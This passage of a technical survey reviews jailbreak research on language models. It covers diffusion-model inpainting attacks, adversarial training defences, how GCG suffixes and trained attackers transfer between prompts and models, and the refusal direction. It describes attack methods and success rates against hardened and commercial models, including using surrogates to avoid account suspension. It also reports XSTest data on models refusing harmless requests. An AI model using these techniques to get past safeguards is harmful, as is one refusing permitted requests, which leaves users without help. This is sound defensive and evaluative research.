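The attack thus samples prompts in proportion to how often they occur together with *y*\*, which is different from choosing the prompts that most reliably produce it. Suppose that a response follows only three prompts in the data:

| Prompt | Occurrences | Followed by *y*\* | Share of samples given *y*\* | Chance of leading to *y*\* |
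|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% |
| B | 60 | 15 | 30% | 25% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10% | 100% |

A prompt sampled given *y*\* leads to that response 20.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a prompt drawn at random from the 665 occurrences. Even so, most samples are copies of A, the least effective prompt.

The attacker can make up for this by drawing many samples. If a share *α* of them would succeed against a given target, the chance that at least one of *N* independent samples succeeds is

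$$1-(1-\alpha)^N.$$

If one prompt in a thousand works, the chance of finding at least one that works is 9.5% with 100 samples and 86.5% with 2,000. Lüdke and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts per behaviour for their main tests, so even a very small *α* would usually be enough.

### Why sampled prompts should work on another model

To argue that *α* will not be negligible, Lüdke and colleagues make two assumptions about total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They assume that the diffusion model's prompts for *y*\* are within *ε*₁ of the natural distribution *q*(*x* | *y*\*), and that the target's responses to every prompt are within *ε*₂ of natural responses. Let *S* be the set of prompts whose natural responses exceed the required harm score by at least *ε*₂. These prompts also reach the required score on the target, because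 a difference of *ε*₂ between the distributions can lower an average score between 0 and 1 by at most *ε*₂. Therefore

$$\alpha\ \ge\ q(S\mid y^\star)-\varepsilon_1.$$

If *S* contains 5% of the natural prompts for the response and *ε*₁ is 0.03, at least 2% of samples will succeed. If *ε*₁ is 0.05 or more, the lower bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't guarantee any successes.

The assumption about the target is doubtful for any model with safety training, because that training is meant to make responses to harmful prompts differ from those in natural text. Lüdke and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that *q* can be any distribution close to both models, including the target's own. The inequality then holds but loses its predictive value, because only an experiment can show whether the diffusion model's prompts overlap with those that still break the target.

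They found a great deal of overlap in their experiments. Inpainting with LLaDA-MoE, a diffusion model with open weights, succeeded on all 100 JailbreakBench behaviours against three ordinary chat models. Best-of-N, which only scrambles words and alters characters at random, did too, so these models were too weak to reveal a difference between the two attacks. The next table gives success rates on three hardened versions of Llama-3-8B. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal activations during training, circuit breakers redirect its internal representations of harmful content, and MixAT trains on a mixture of token and embedding attacks.

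| Attack | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, optimised on each model | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Best-of-N | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases by an uncensored Llama 3 | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Inpainting with Dream | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| Inpainting with LLaDA-MoE | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The paraphrasing attack is the most useful comparison because it also sends 2,000 fluent prompts per behaviour. Fluency and repeated attempts alone were enough to beat GCG on all three models, but not to match inpainting with LLaDA-MoE. Using a diffusion model is not enough to match it either, since Dream, another diffusion model, did worse than the paraphrases. Dream was trained on 580 billion tokens, compared with 20 trillion for LLaDA-MoE, and its developers first trained it as an autoregressive model. Diffusion models tuned to answer questions were also poor at inpainting, so Lüdke and colleagues suggest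 that developers could release only those versions.

The prompts also worked on GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. With 100 attempts per behaviour, inpainting succeeded on 53% of behaviours and Best-of-N on 13%. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes inpainting as a nearly free baseline for later diffusion attacks. The prompts take little effort to prepare, but at 2,000 per behaviour, a test on JailbreakBench takes 200,000 calls to the target. Lüdke and colleagues leave these calls out of their efficiency comparison.

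Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) start from inpainting and train the diffusion model further in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. The model generates prompts for a described behaviour, a judge scores the target's responses, and training favours prompts whose responses score higher. They trained on 60 JailbreakBench behaviours and tested on the other 40. Against the circuit-breaker model, their attack succeeded on 72% of the test behaviours and plain inpainting on 25%, under a stricter threshold for harm than in the earlier study. Unlike plain inpainting, their method requires many queries to a target during training.

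### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if natural text makes it likely to occur with a harmful response. For a model with weights *θ*, they add up the probability of the prompt together with every harmful response:

$$\tilde p_\theta(x)=\sum_{y:\,h(y)=1}p_\theta(x,y).$$

The corresponding quantity for natural text is *q̃*(*x*), and a prompt is data-specific if its *q̃*(*x*) is high. Hu and colleagues expect a data-specific prompt to have a similar value for every model, close to *q̃*(*x*), because developers train their models on much the same text.

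A model-specific prompt exploits one model. On that model, its value is higher than that of natural text and much higher than its own value on other models. A typical GCG suffix would be model-specific, whereas a harmful request in the past tense would be data-specific.

The definition mixes how common a prompt is with how often it leads to harm. If the *y*\* in the earlier example is harmful, prompt A counts as six times as data-specific as prompt C, although C always produces the response and A rarely does. An unusual request that every model would answer harmfully therefore gets a low value. The definition is also hard to apply because a chat model doesn't readily provide an estimate of how likely a user is to send a particular prompt.

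Hu and colleagues tested transfer by taking prompts from attacks on Llama-3-8B and sending them to Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B, Zephyr-7B and two hardened versions of Llama-3-8B. Inpainting prompts succeeded much more often than those from GCG or Best-of-N. One would expect this of data-specific prompts, but it only weakly confirms the explanation, because shared training data is meant to explain transfer. The two hardened versions also share most of their training with the source model.

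### Distributional adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training makes a model more robust around the prompts on a fixed list. Distributional adversarial training (DAT), Hu and colleagues' method, first extends the list by inpainting. For each behaviour in HarmBench's training split, they sampled 1,000 prompts from LLaDA-8B, an earlier diffusion model, and tried them on the model they wanted to harden. They kept the 16 prompts per behaviour whose responses a judge rated most harmful, 1,600 prompts in all.

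They then applied continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings of a prompt instead of changing its tokens. For each prompt *x*, the algorithm looks for the perturbation *δ* that maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{refusal}}\mid x+\delta),$$

where *y* is the harmful response and *y*_refusal a refusal. Training then adjusts the weights to lower this value. A further penalty keeps the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations close to what it was before.

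Hu and colleagues justify the sampling with a bound on the population robust risk, the average worst-case loss over natural text, here restricted to harmful responses. Let *R*_diff be the same average with prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss never exceeds *M* in absolute value, and the diffusion model's prompts are on average within a total variation of *ε* of the natural ones, then

$$\big|R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\mathrm{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

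Take a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that *M* = 1, and suppose that the model fails on 20% of the diffusion model's prompts. With *ε* = 0.05, the failure rate on natural prompts lies between 10% and 30%. With *ε* = 0.4, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. (For a loss between 0 and 1, the same argument gives a bound of *ε* instead of 2*ε*, which would narrow the first range to between 15% and 25%.)

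The argument therefore depends on *ε*, which Hu and colleagues assume to be small and do not measure. Measuring it directly would require the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful responses, which nobody has. Even a small *ε* would not carry over directly to the trained models, because the bound concerns all of the diffusion model's prompts, and training used only the most harmful 1.6% of them, though that selection may well be good for training.

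### Results and best-of-all ASR

Hu and colleagues tested the hardened models on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours with five attacks: GCG, Best-of-N, inpainting, PAIR (in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt using the target's replies) and direct sampling, which sends the original request 1,000 times. They also report the best-of-all ASR, the share of behaviours broken by at least one attack. If *s*ₐ(*b*) is 1 when attack *a* succeeds on behaviour *b* and 0 otherwise, then for *B* behaviours

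$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best-of-all}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max_a s_a(b).$$

The figures below are for Llama-3-8B. XSTest is a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusals, so a higher rate of compliance is better.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Best-of-all | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
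| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Sampled prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The CAT model would have looked very robust without the inpainting test. No other attack succeeded on more than 13% of behaviours, and together the others broke at most 17%, the sum of their success rates. Inpainting broke 88%, which is also the best-of-all ASR, so the other attacks broke nothing that inpainting had missed.

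Adding an attack can never lower a best-of-all score, so scores are comparable between models only if the set of attacks is the same. On this set, DAT scored 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT, the best earlier defence. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT scored 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance in a test of 100 behaviours.

For Llama-3-8B, however, most of the improvement is against inpainting, the attack that DAT trained on. Inpainting's success rate was 56 percentage points lower after DAT than after CAT, and PAIR's was five points lower, but GCG's rose from 4% to 8%. The Qwen results are better evidence of general robustness, since GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N all succeeded less often after DAT than after CAT. The test behaviours come from a different benchmark than the training behaviours, but JailbreakBench took some of its items from HarmBench,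 so the two sets may overlap. Hu and colleagues also motivate their method with past-tense and translated requests, but the five attacks they test include neither.

### Which parts of the training matter

DAT needs both of its components, sampled prompts and perturbation. Training on the 1,600 sampled prompts without perturbation reduced inpainting's success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N still had a success rate of 88%. CAT alone protected the model better against Best-of-N but left it vulnerable to inpainting.

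Training on more prompts per behaviour also helped. In separate runs on Llama-3-8B, inpainting succeeded on 54% of behaviours after training with one sampled prompt per behaviour and on 22% with 16. Compliance on XSTest stayed at around 40% throughout. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence for their theorem, but *ε* is a property of the diffusion model, so drawing more prompts from the model does not reduce it. The experiment shows that a larger and more varied training set helps, which could be true even if the diffusion model represented natural prompts poorly.

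Hu and colleagues also compared the 16 best of the 1,000 prompts with the 16 worst. At equal compliance on harmless requests, the model trained on the best prompts resisted inpainting on 78% of behaviours, and the model trained on the worst resisted it on 39%. Training on even a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%. The researchers conclude that training prompts have to be data-specific. But they ranked the prompts by effectiveness on the target model, and an effective model-specific prompt would also rank highly. A more direct test would train one model on inpainting prompts and another on equally effective GCG prompts, with everything else the same.

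### The cost in refused harmless requests

DAT reduced Llama-3-8B's compliance on XSTest from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same as CAT. DAT's extra robustness therefore brought no further loss of compliance, but adversarial training still made the model considerably less helpful. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT, compared with 54.4% with CAT and 38.8% with MixAT. The circuit-breaker model seems to have avoided the problem, with 67.2% compliance, but its developers used XSTest in training.

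General knowledge declined much less. Accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, was 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after it for Llama, and fell from 78.9% to 77.3% for Qwen. Developers can weaken the training to keep more of the original helpfulness. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT to a compliance rate close to the original model's, it was about as robust against inpainting as earlier methods, which had much lower compliance rates.

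### What remains tied to data

None of these methods starts from nothing. The table lists what people supplied for each and what access to a target the preparation required.

| Method | Supplied by people | Access to a target |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer of Perez and colleagues | A short instruction and a trained classifier | None for the first half-million questions |
| Joint search of Jones and colleagues | A score for the behaviour | Weights |
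| Investigator of Li and colleagues | Ordinary prompts and harmful target responses | Outputs and their probabilities |
| Inpainting | Behaviours and a target response for each | None |
| Trained diffusion attacker of Limbach and colleagues | Behaviours and a judge | Outputs |
| GPT-Red | Goals and environments | Outputs, often with probabilities |

Inpainting counts as data-free if the target response is part of the goal, since the attacker needs no example of a successful prompt. But a target response contains far more information than a class label. JailbreakBench supplies a target response for each behaviour, and an opening that agrees to a request usually restates it, so the diffusion model gets a good description of the prompt it has to write. The diffusion model was also trained on a vast amount of text, which may include published jailbreaks.

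Real attackers know what they want and can write the opening of a suitable answer themselves, so the attack's reliance on target responses does not exaggerate the danger the way a classifier attack's reliance on a private validation set can. The attack is more accurately described as "free of example prompts" than as "data-free".

The list of behaviours is a more serious limitation for an evaluator, because inpainting varies the wording of the listed goals but adds no new ones. Hu and colleagues' bound doesn't account for the missing goals, because it assumes that the harmful responses come from their natural distribution, whereas the experiments took them from a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark's topics cover 70% of attackers' requests, and the model fails on 20% of those requests and 60% of the others. The overall failure rate is 32%, but a test on the benchmark's topics would give 20%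 even with a perfect diffusion model.

A model can also help write the list of test goals. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o extract descriptions of abnormal behaviour from a psychiatric diagnostic manual, and built 3,804 test goals from them. With 25 attempts per goal, their investigator elicited about 81% of these behaviours from Llama-3.1-8B. People can't check every response to that many goals, so the result depends heavily on the judge, which was also Llama-3.1-8B.

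## How often attacks transfer between prompts and between models

An attack that works on one benchmark goal and one model may also work on other goals and models. How often it does determines what an attacker gains from using a surrogate model and how far an evaluator can generalise from a test on one model.

### Two kinds of transfer

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) separates transfer within a model from transfer between models. A suffix transfers within a model if the attacker optimised it for one prompt and it also works on another. It transfers between models if it also works on a model the attacker did not use in the search, with either the original prompt or a new one. A test that changes the prompt and the model together can't show which change made an attack fail.

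Universality means success on many inputs, and it is distinct from transfer. An attacker can aim for it by optimising a suffix on many prompts at once, but success on those prompts is not transfer, because the search used them. A suffix can be universal on one model and fail on another, or it can work on ten models for only a single request. For example, the universal suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised for Llama-2-7B-Chat transferred to most new prompts on that model, but this does not show whether it works on other models.

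To measure transfer between prompts, Ball and colleagues ran GCG with 100 random seeds for each of the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours on each of four open models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 behaviours, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Transfer was common on Qwen2.5-3B and rare on Llama-3.2-1B, with Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat in between. Some prompts were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many prompts.

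Some suffixes failed on the prompt they were optimised for but worked on others, so an evaluator who tries each suffix only on its own prompt will miss some working attacks.

The similarity between a new request and the original one had little effect on whether a suffix transferred. In a statistical model of the results, prompt similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success. The full model, which also gave every prompt and every suffix its own overall success rate, accounted for 61% to 79%.

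In a smaller run on Llama-3.2-1B, Ball and colleagues tried 2,000 ordinary GCG suffixes on each of 20 prompts that had all failed without a suffix. Only 552 of the 40,000 combinations succeeded, or 1.4%. That is still an average of about 28 working suffixes per prompt, though the successes were probably concentrated on the more vulnerable prompts.

### A small source-by-target matrix

Results for transfer between models fit into a matrix with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) give a small matrix of this kind in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*. Their attack keeps a probability for every vocabulary token at each of 20 suffix positions, uses the gradient to shift those probabilities, and finally takes the most probable token for each position. They optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat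 and Vicuna-7B and tested them with 200 behaviours, 50 from each of four benchmarks. The last row of the matrix gives the attack success rate (ASR) when they attacked each target directly.

| Source | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Falcon | MPT | Mistral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 26.5% | 47.0% | 21.0% |
| Vicuna | 16.5% | 31.5% | 24.5% | 29.0% | 49.0% | 20.0% |
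| The target itself | 20.5% | 31.5% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 60.0% | no access |

In the two diagonal cells, 20.5% and 31.5%, source and target are the same model. Their average, 26.0%, shows how strong the attack is for someone who has the target's weights. (These two figures are for suffixes optimised for one behaviour each. Biswas and colleagues do not specify whether the transferred suffixes were of that kind. With one suffix for each benchmark, the diagonal would be 12.5% and 37.5%.)

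The average of a row, excluding the diagonal cell, measures how useful a model is as a surrogate. It is 27.6% for Llama-2 and 27.8% for Vicuna, so the two are about equally good surrogates here, although Vicuna was easier to attack directly. The average of a column, also excluding the diagonal cell, measures how exposed a target is to attackers who lack its weights. It is 48.0% for Mistral, 22.5% for Falcon and 20.5% for GPT-3.5.

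Each average depends on which models the researchers included. Removing Mistral from the targets would lower Llama-2's row average from 27.6% to 22.8% for the same attack. The two row averages can exceed the diagonal average because one easy target raises both rows.

Biswas and colleagues do not report how often the models complied without a suffix, so the results in Mistral's column may be largely due to weak refusals. They also report limited success with GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models but give no figures.

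### The dispute over GCG triggers

Zou and colleagues presented GCG in 2023 as a way to make universal and transferable suffixes. Their best-known evidence was an attack prepared on Vicuna models that reached an ASR of about 34% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If such suffixes worked on models in general, anyone with modest computing power and a few free models could attack almost any commercial service.

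Meade and colleagues tested transfer between models on 13 open models in 2024. They optimised three triggers on each of three sets of models that had worked for Zou and colleagues: Vicuna-7B alone, Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B, and those two with two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They used the same 25 AdvBench instructions to optimise the triggers and to try them on other models, so the test did not also involve transfer between prompts. They reported how much adding the trigger changed the attack success rate (ASR).

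Triggers from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and triggers from the Vicuna-only sets had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The mean difference was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, whose developers had trained them for safety on preferences between alternative answers. Models that had learned to refuse only from example answers were generally easier targets, but there were exceptions among models without preference training, such as OpenChat-3.5-7B.

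Next, Meade and colleagues optimised nine sets of three triggers on the preference-trained models themselves. They again found no consistent transfer, even within the same family, between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat. However, many of these triggers hardly worked even on the models they were optimised on. Triggers optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its ASR by an average of only four percentage points. Of the three triggers optimised on both Llama 2 models together, two elicited nothing harmful from either. These failures are therefore stronger evidence that GCG rarely found a working trigger for such models than that working triggers don't transfer.

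A mean of zero is also consistent with some transfer. Because the measure can't go below zero, none of the nine triggers tested, three from each of three sets, can have raised the ASR on the three models. But if 28% of such triggers worked on a given model, all nine would still fail there about one time in 20.

Meade and colleagues claim only that most GCG runs yield no good trigger and that a trigger from one set of source models fails on most other models. They do not deny that a trigger could transfer to preference-trained models. They write that their results do not contradict those of Zou and colleagues, some of which they reproduced, including the transfer to GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. The 2025 journal version has a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

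The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the methods differ. Zou and colleagues judged success by looking for refusal phrases, while Meade and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Meade and colleagues also used a more varied set of instructions, whereas 25 of the original AdvBench instructions contain the word "bomb". Comparing results on commercial models is harder still, because their operators may have blocked the published triggers and outsiders don't know what filters surround the model.

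Both papers can be right, because one shows that transferable triggers exist and the other shows that they are hard to produce reliably. The first finding matters more to the operator of a commercial model, since an attacker can make many triggers and needs only one that works. An evaluator has more reason to care about the second, because a new model may be easy to attack even if a few borrowed triggers all fail on it.

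*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses AmpleGCG as a baseline. AmpleGCG is a model trained to write GCG-style suffixes, and it gets no feedback from the target. With 512 suffixes per behaviour, it succeeded on none of 40 behaviours against Llama-3-8B and on 25% against Qwen2.5-7B, while GCG, run directly on each model, succeeded on 60% and 82%. With a lower threshold for harm, AmpleGCG's rates rose to 20% and 62%, and GCG's to 93% and 100%. In these tests, trying many suffixes did not make up for the lack of access to the target.

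The robustness of preference-trained models has not lasted as well. Llama-3-8B, which also had preference training, complied with 97% of harmful goals under one attack in the 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues.

### The transfer ratio

Xu and colleagues compared 13 attack methods, not including GCG. They prepared prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and sent them unchanged to three open targets (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). If an attack's ASR is *α* on the source and *η* on the target, the transfer ratio is

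$$\gamma=\frac{\eta}{\alpha}.$$

A transfer ratio of 1 means the attack works as well on the target model as on the source. LLM-Adaptive, which tunes a prompt using the source model's output probabilities, had the highest average transfer attack success rate, at 43.4%. Its average transfer ratio was only 0.46 because it had worked so well on most of the source models.

Three methods had average ratios above 1: PAIR, Flip (which rearranges the text of the request) and DrAttack (which relies on strategies designed by people). Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source is safer than the target, so a prompt that fails on the source still gets past the target's weaker safeguards. This is plausible, but averaging the ratios exaggerates the effect. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of goals on a safe source and 50% on a weak one, and prompts from either source succeed on 10% of goals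 on the target. The ratios are 5 and 0.2, which average 2.6, even though the average ASR falls from 26% on the sources to 10% on the target.

The next table compares the published average ratio with a simpler one, the average transfer ASR divided by the average ASR on the four sources. The source rates come from the same survey.

| Attack | Average ASR on sources | Average transfer ASR | Published average ratio | Ratio of the two averages |
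|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 74.3% | 43.4% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| PAP | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 78.5% | 32.3% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |

(PAP and ReNeLLM disguise the harmful request as a harmless task.) By the simpler measure, every attack in the table was weaker after transfer. DrAttack has by far the highest published ratio, but its prompts worked on only 11.4% of goals, and its source rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude to 49.5% on DeepSeek. The ratio is therefore a poor way to rank attacks by danger. The transfer ASR is better for that, and the ratio is useful only alongside the source rate.

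Transfer of a prompt is also different from the generality of a method. Someone may be able to run the same method afresh on many models even if no single prompt works on all of them. Xu and colleagues measure generality with a concentration index,

$$\mathrm{CIPA}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j}\right)^2,$$

where *α*ᵢ is the ASR on model *i*. With ten models, the index is 0.10 if the method works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16. It succeeded on more than 90% of goals on six models and on 5% or less on the other four, which were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. Those four are all closed models, whereas the targets in the transfer test were all open, so the 43.4% says little about how LLM-Adaptive's prompts would do against a commercial service. The index also ignores the level of success,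 and a method that succeeds on 1% of goals everywhere gets the ideal score.

### One surrogate and 45 targets

The study with the most targets is *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 46 models from 13 families and uses one of them, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as the surrogate for the other 45. Because it has only one surrogate, it can compare targets but not surrogates.

A fine-tuned language model first writes a jailbreak prompt for each of 169 combinations of harm, setting and type of attack. The search then adjusts the embeddings of part of that prompt, plus 20 additional positions, to raise a score *L*. The score is high when the surrogate is likely to begin its answer by agreeing and unlikely to begin by refusing. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of the search, which maximise

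$$\mathcal{O}^{\pm}(e)=L(e)\pm\lambda\,\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(e)\rVert,$$

where *e* holds the adjustable embeddings and *λ* and *ε* are fixed weights. The minus version favours points where the score is high and changes little nearby. The plus version favours points where it is still changing steeply. Finally, each embedding becomes the nearest token, and the resulting text goes to the targets.

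Averaged over the two versions, the reported transfer ASR ranges from 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 67.7% on OpenChat-3.6-8B, with 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The closed models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The success rates include attacks that would have worked without optimisation. On GLM-4-9B, the unoptimised prompts had an ASR of 34.5% and the transferred ones 33.5%, so optimising on the surrogate added nothing. Wu and colleagues report no unoptimised baseline for the closed models, so the surrogate's contribution there is unknown.

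Two other reported results would be important if confirmed. On 17 of the 36 open targets, prompts transferred from Qwen2.5-14B did better than prompts optimised on the target itself, which would mean that the direct attack was far from the worst case. The minus version did better in every direct attack, but the plus version transferred better to all 45 targets. Wu and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring prompts may fit the surrogate too closely.

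However, the figures contain patterns that measurements should not have. In the direct attacks, the gap between the two versions is exactly 14.4 percentage points for 21 of 37 models. In the transfer results, the last digits of the two rates are both even or both odd for all 45 targets. If the percentages had been measured and rounded separately, this would happen for only about half the targets. The paper does not explain either pattern. Until someone explains them or repeats the experiment, it is safer not to rely on Wu and colleagues' figures for individual models.

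### Transferring a trained attacker

An attacker can also transfer a model that writes prompts instead of the prompts themselves. Limbach and colleagues tested this with Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), the method behind their trained diffusion attacker. IHO pairs prompts whose answers the judge scored high for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, *p*⁺, with prompts whose answers scored low, *p*⁻, and trains the attacker to minimise

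$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here *π*₀ is the probability that the original attacker assigns to a prompt, *π*_θ is the probability after training, and *σ* is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of *p*⁺ and halves that of *p*⁻, then with *β* = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. The improved attacker then writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats up to six times, with thousands of queries each time.

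The trained attacker transferred well to new behaviours on the same model. With 512 attempts per behaviour, it succeeded on 62% of the training behaviours and 72% of the new ones on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. On the version with latent adversarial training, the rates were 55% and 45%. The new behaviours seem to have been slightly easier, since other attacks also did better on them.

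Attackers did best on the model they had trained on and nearly as well on models of similar robustness. An attacker trained on a weakly defended model was ineffective against a strongly defended one. One trained on a strongly defended model also lost effectiveness against weak ones, which Limbach and colleagues attribute to its having learned to get around defences that weak models lack.

Their test of GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an interface with an undisclosed content filter, does not fit this rule. With 128 attempts per behaviour, an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of the behaviours, compared with 85.0% for one trained on GLM itself. The difference is only three behaviours out of 40, but by the rule, an attacker trained on the less robust Qwen model should have done badly. Limbach and colleagues suspect that it learned more because its attacks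 succeeded more often at the start of training. Plain inpainting succeeded on 27.5%. These rates come from an automated judge and were lower after a correction based on human labels.

Limbach and colleagues had planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for such work. An attacker who expects to be suspended has good reason to train on a surrogate and query the real target only at the end.

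### Is transfer asymmetric?

Ball and colleagues also tested whether GCG suffixes transfer between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. They consider Llama the better aligned of the two, and its suffixes transferred to Qwen more easily than Qwen's did to Llama. Limbach and colleagues found that transfer gets worse in both directions when two models differ in robustness. The first result suggests that an attacker should choose a well-defended surrogate, while the second suggests choosing one about as robust as the target.

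The two results are compatible because they compare different cells of the matrix. Ball and colleagues compare one direction of transfer with the other, while Limbach and colleagues compare each direction with an attacker trained on the target. The matrix from Biswas and colleagues shows both patterns. Suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on 23.0% of behaviours against Vicuna, and suffixes from Vicuna on 16.5% against Llama-2, so transfer was easier towards the weaker model. But both rates are below those of a direct attack, which succeeded on 31.5% of behaviours against Vicuna and 20.5% against Llama-2. The transfer ratio from Llama-2 to Vicuna is also above 1, since suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded more often on Vicuna (23.0%) than on Llama-2 itself (20.5%).

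This matrix also suggests that the asymmetry may come from the target alone. Suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on Vicuna 73% as often as a direct attack did, and suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on Llama-2 80% as often. The better-aligned source therefore has no advantage once the comparison accounts for how easy each target is to attack. The raw difference, 46 successes against 33 out of 200, could also be due to chance. Ball and colleagues excluded prompts that worked without a suffix, so weak refusals of plain requests cannot explain their result. But Qwen was also the model on which suffixes most often transferred between prompts, so it may be vulnerable to suffixes from any source.

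The attack method could still matter when the target is the weaker model. A GCG suffix is a fixed text, so one that overcame strong safeguards could also overcome weak ones. IHO instead transfers an attacker trained against the source model. If that model is robust, the attacker may learn to make milder requests because the model will answer them. Limbach and colleagues suspect that this happened in a side experiment, where they trained PAIR's attacker against the circuit-breaker model. Average harm rose, but fewer answers passed the 0.8 threshold for success. Against a weak target, such an attacker would keep making milder requests even though the target would answer more harmful ones.

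The number of attempts also differs. Ball and colleagues count each combination of suffix and prompt separately, whereas Limbach and colleagues count a behaviour as broken if any of 512 prompts succeeds. With so many attempts, even a poorly matched attacker may break most behaviours on a weak target. This should make a drop in that direction harder to see, so it can't explain why Limbach and colleagues found one.

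The choice of models limits both results. Ball and colleagues tested only one pair of models, which differ in size and developer as well as in alignment. Limbach and colleagues tested more pairs, but their hardened models are mostly versions of Llama-3-8B. Attacks may therefore transfer well between the hardened models because they share a base model rather than because they are similarly robust. A clearer test would run fixed suffixes and trained attackers on the same models, including hardened versions of several base models, with the same number of attempts. It would also report every cell of the matrix, including the diagonal.

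## Why some attacks transfer

A GCG suffix looks like noise, and the search that produces it uses only the source model. If the suffix also works on another model, the two models must have something in common. Researchers have looked for it in the models' training data, their internal representations and the way they refuse.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed the first explanation, for image classifiers, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). As Ball and colleagues summarise it, different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can easily change. An attack that exploits such a pattern in one classifier should therefore work on others trained on similar data. The SNLI trigger "nobody" is an example from text. It exploited a habit of the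 crowd workers and transferred to another classifier. If chat models behave the same way, attacks should transfer better between models whose training data overlap more, and the natural prompts that Hu and colleagues call data-specific should transfer better than gibberish.

The second explanation is that two models may represent the same inputs similarly in their activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. A prompt that one model handles badly would then also cause problems for the other. If so, attacks should transfer better between models with more similar activations, and making two models' activations more similar should increase transfer.

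According to the third explanation, safety training gives different models a similar internal signal for refusal, and transferable attacks suppress it. The most effective suffixes should then be the ones that weaken this signal most, whatever the request.

These explanations can all be true at once. Similar training data could produce similar activations, and safety training could then link refusal to similar parts of those activations.

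### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a simple way to locate a refusal signal. They averaged a model's activations at the final token over a set of harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts and subtracted:

$$\mathbf v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

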